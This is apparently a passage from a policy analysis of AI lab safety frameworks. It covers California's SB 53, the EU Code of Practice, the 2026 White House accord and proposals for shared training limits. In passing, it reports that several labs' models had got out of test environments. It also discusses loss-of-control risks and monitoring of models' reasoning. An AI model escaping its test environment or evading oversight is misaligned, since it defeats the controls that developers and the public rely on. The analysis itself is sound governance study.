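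**Law** has the least support as a direct cause. None of the companies cited a legal duty to pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* noted that the US government was still working out its rules for reviewing models before release. Law may have had more effect on disclosure. Anthropic reported its research threshold in a prospectus, where a misleading statement can bring legal liability. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

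How much a pause would disrupt a lab's work helps to explain which pauses the labs were willing to make. These lasted from two weeks to about four months, and each company decided when its own pause would end, whereas Anthropic's old promise could have required it to stop for years.

This also makes Anthropic's conduct in November easier to reconcile with its argument in February that a careful company should not pause alone. Anthropic is unlikely to fall behind the frontier in six weeks, and Amodei still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. On that view, safety requires much longer pauses than labs can take without falling behind.

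Voluntary pauses are also harder to judge than promised ones. Under RSP 1.0, if Anthropic had trained a model without the required safeguards, an outsider could have accused it of breaking a commitment. If it had begun pretraining its next model in November 2026 as planned, critics could have called the decision reckless, but they would have struggled to find a sentence in the RSP that the decision violated.

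## Law and joint pledges as causes of convergence

California and the European Union now require the largest developers to put their safety practices in writing and can fine companies that break the rules, whereas an outsider who catches a lab breaking a voluntary framework can only complain. If legal pressure makes frameworks more alike, the effect should be clearest in the documents that companies wrote to satisfy these laws.

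### What the two laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which must explain how the company:

- sets and tests for thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- reduces that risk, and checks that its measures are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
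- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight;
- applies recognised standards, enforces the framework internally and decides when to update it.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A developer could set a very high threshold for biological weapons and still comply, provided it described the threshold and followed what it had written.

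The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did that month, must still comply with the Act.

The Code's safety and security chapter is more demanding than SB 53. Signatories must assess four named dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, and they may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though a regulator can question that judgement.

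| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Signatories with a systemic-risk model, presumed to be any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Changes | New text and reasons published within 30 days of a material change | Changelog with reasons; updated text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
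| Review | Yearly | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, sought by the state's attorney general | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act |

The EU's AI Office receives a signatory's complete framework, while the public may get only a summary. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU, so the full text may contain details that outsiders cannot compare with rivals' policies.

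### Which elements came after the law

Comparing the frameworks before and after each law helps test whether the law caused convergence. If companies added an element only once a law required it, legal pressure is a good explanation. If the element was already common, the law can at most have kept it in place or spread it to the remaining companies.

| Element | Before the laws | In OpenAI's legal document | Did the law come first? |
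|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | In Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks since 2023 | Three tiers | No |
| Rules for internal use | In all three leading labs' frameworks by September 2025 | Covers some internal models | No |
| Manipulation | OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 | Listed as a danger, without tiers | Yes, for its return at OpenAI |
| Loss of control | OpenAI studied related abilities but set no levels for most of them | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Yes, for the tiers at OpenAI |
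| Deadline for publishing changes | None in OpenAI's PF | 30 days | Yes |

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the best evidence that law forces frameworks to converge. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and it writes in the newer document that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. But its legal document lists harmful manipulation because the EU's Code of Practice does.

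The Code may also help explain why Google added a manipulation threshold to its framework in September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code came out. But Google could have addressed manipulation only in a separate legal document, so its decision to put the threshold in its main framework suggests that the law was not its only reason.

The law also influenced the wording of OpenAI's document. Its definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, wording that comes from SB 53. Several of its headings, such as "systemic risk acceptance determination", come from the EU's Code. Much of the outline came from the laws, and OpenAI used its existing thresholds for the upper tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

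A required heading can have little effect on the rest of a framework. For example, OpenAI's legal document covers CBRN risks, which include nuclear and radiological weapons, but its upper tiers mention only biological and chemical ones. A model that helped only with nuclear weapons would therefore fall under a listed risk without reaching an upper tier.

Some additions are more useful. OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. It will also decide every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

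Most of what SB 53 requires was already common practice, including capability thresholds and protection for model weights. The Act's list of topics so closely resembles existing frameworks that lawmakers probably used them as a starting point. The labs' frameworks already shared a basic structure before either law applied to them. The laws made that structure harder to abandon and added a few subjects that some labs had left out.

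### Why companies keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a compliance framework for California law and a voluntary safety policy. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published its own in May 2026. In announcing it, OpenAI wrote that its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

A separate voluntary policy lets a company try out a new safeguard without turning it into a legal duty, cover a dangerous model that falls below the law's computing threshold, and respond to a new danger before lawmakers recognise it.

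However, a company's strictest promises may be unenforceable. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, rested on a rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53. In that document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but does not repeat the disputed rule. If the same complaint were made today, OpenAI could reply that the rule belongs to a voluntary policy.

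SB 53 still offers some protection in such a case, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could break this rule. But the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a genuine disagreement over an ambiguous clause would probably not count as a violation.

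A lab's compliance framework is sometimes broader than its voluntary policy. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks, for which the RSP has no threshold, and OpenAI's covers manipulation, which the PF leaves out. A reader who compares only the voluntary policies will therefore miss some of the convergence that the laws have produced.

The legal documents can also be weak on subjects they do cover. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages risks from internal use but does not limit that use. Anthropic could therefore meet the requirement without the binding rules that Nathan Calvin found missing.

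### Does liability reward vague promises?

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to write one that is hard to break. Suppose a developer considers promising that fewer than 1 in 100 expert attacks on its filters will succeed, and thinks it has a 10% chance of missing that target. With a fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000. If it promises "appropriate" filters instead, the expected penalty is close to zero, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation.

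OpenAI's legal document has a lot of cautious wording. OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life and that the company "may solicit" advice from outside experts, which commits it to neither.

But labs made vague commitments before they faced this liability. OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" risk in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Google replaced several specific promises with weaker ones a week before the signing, though it may have had the bill in mind. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after SB 53 took effect, but by then it had a separate compliance framework, so liability under the law is a poor explanation for that change.

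The small fine also weakens the objection. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must publish a framework. Companies probably worry more about the embarrassment of a public case, and vague wording protects them from that too.

European law creates a different incentive, because a company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million and the AI Office can examine whether its measures are adequate. Vague wording therefore gives less protection, and a company might even prefer specific commitments because they give it something definite to show the regulator.

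Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring each company to state certain figures, such as how often attacks on its safeguards succeed, while letting it choose its own target for each. A company might choose easy targets, but outsiders could at least compare them with its rivals' targets.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

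Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should establish:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
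3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, which probably explains the language about hacking.

The outside audit is potentially the most valuable part because it would examine whether the controls work. The yearly review in Anthropic's RSP covers only procedures, which matter less and are easier to check. But the four layers include no common standard for the auditor, and the findings go to the company's own board.

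The accord also creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The text mentions that laws might eventually follow. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

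The accord resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care code more than the nuclear industry's INPO, because a company that ignores it does not face low grades, higher insurance premiums or a forced shutdown. Its outside auditor is an improvement on the original Responsible Care code, which had none, but adding outside certification to that code later had no detectable effect on emissions.

The accord could still lead to convergence, because the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. So far there is little sign that it has changed what the companies do. In October, Anthropic gave outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Amodei had committed the company to doing so about two weeks before the signing.

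### Proposals to bind every lab

The main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment was the fear of stopping alone. A limit that applied to every leading lab would remove that reason. OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed shared limits in the autumn of 2026, but of different kinds.

**OpenAI's call for national rules.** On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supports mandatory federal requirements based on what models can do. He also called for common standards on when developers should slow down or stop. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to adopt similar laws, which could become a national standard in practice. It supports SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which it says all emphasise transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

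Lehane also endorsed four California bills, two of them on independent safety assessors and AI auditors, and wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of the four. He did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before every lab had to stop.

OpenAI's more detailed federal blueprint has a similar gap. It would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Suppose each evaluation occupies the whole staff for 20 days, the deadline is 30 days, and three labs submit models at once. CAISI would finish the first evaluation on day 20, but the other two labs could release their models on day 30, before their evaluations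 were finished. The rule would be strict only if CAISI had enough staff for its busiest weeks.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they can better understand and monitor their models. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

A model predicts text in small pieces called tokens. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻ᴸ for the right token. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code as about 0.99, a probability of 37%. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further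 "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%.

Pachocki admits that he does not know what those capabilities will be and that labs may not be testing for them. Existing frameworks set thresholds only for dangers that someone has already thought of. A limit on perplexity has the advantage that it could stop a lab before a new danger caused harm.

Pachocki's proposal leaves most details open. He does not say where the first limit would be or when it would begin, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He says labs would need, for example, a replacement for today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning before going further, but somebody would have to decide when it was good enough.

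Loss per token is also difficult to compare across labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 84. If one divides the page into 105 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60, and the second appears to have passed the level that worries Pachocki. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem.

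It would not solve two other problems that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised on 4 December. First, each lab measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. A shared test would need an owner that every lab trusted to keep the text out of training data. Second, a limit on pretraining could encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. By his figures, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Pachocki also called for "other measurements", which would need to detect differences in capability that loss misses.

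OpenAI published its own perplexity figures with the proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing rivals' positions makes teams less careful, but labs could hardly agree on a common limit without knowing how close each was to it.

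In his November essay, Amodei called for a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow some of these and hopes to formalize its steps over time. Its RSP, last revised in July, does not yet include them.

The most concrete idea is the speed limit, which would make a lab wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic's trial version, with a 14-day wait, would allow at most 26 such steps a year even if training took no time. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for the law would allow at most four to six.

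A speed limit also needs a definition of "much more capable". If the wait applied only when a single improvement doubled a model's abilities, a lab could slightly more than double them through four 20% improvements in a row and never have to wait. Amodei describes the proposal as an "early outline", and any law based on it would have to define the term and decide who sets the overall pace.

He has at least identified who could check compliance, because embedded evaluators would see models before release. They would still need protection from the company they were checking, such as a legal right of access that the company could not withdraw.

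Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A company in the lead stands to gain from a limit that keeps its rivals from catching up. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's first plan in September, so at least some rivals saw an advantage in it too.

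| Proposal | What it would limit | What remains undefined | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Development or release that fails a shared safety standard | The level at which labs must stop | Independent assessors under federal rules |
| Pachocki, November | Pretraining beyond a common level of perplexity, and other measures | The limit, the start date and a common test | The labs, checking one another's safety claims |
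| Amodei, November | The speed of self-improvement and of the frontier as a whole | How large an advance triggers the wait, and who sets the pace | Auditors and embedded evaluators |

Pachocki's proposal has the weakest checks. The Rupture Brief reports that neither his essay nor one that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November names an outside verifier. If a lab reported its own score, rivals would have to trust it just when it had most to gain by cheating. Rivals that did not trust it would have as much reason to keep going as before. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also violate competition law unless a government approved it.

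A statute could provide both the approval and the inspectors. However, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, where several frontier safety bills are pending and Democrats will take control of both chambers in January.
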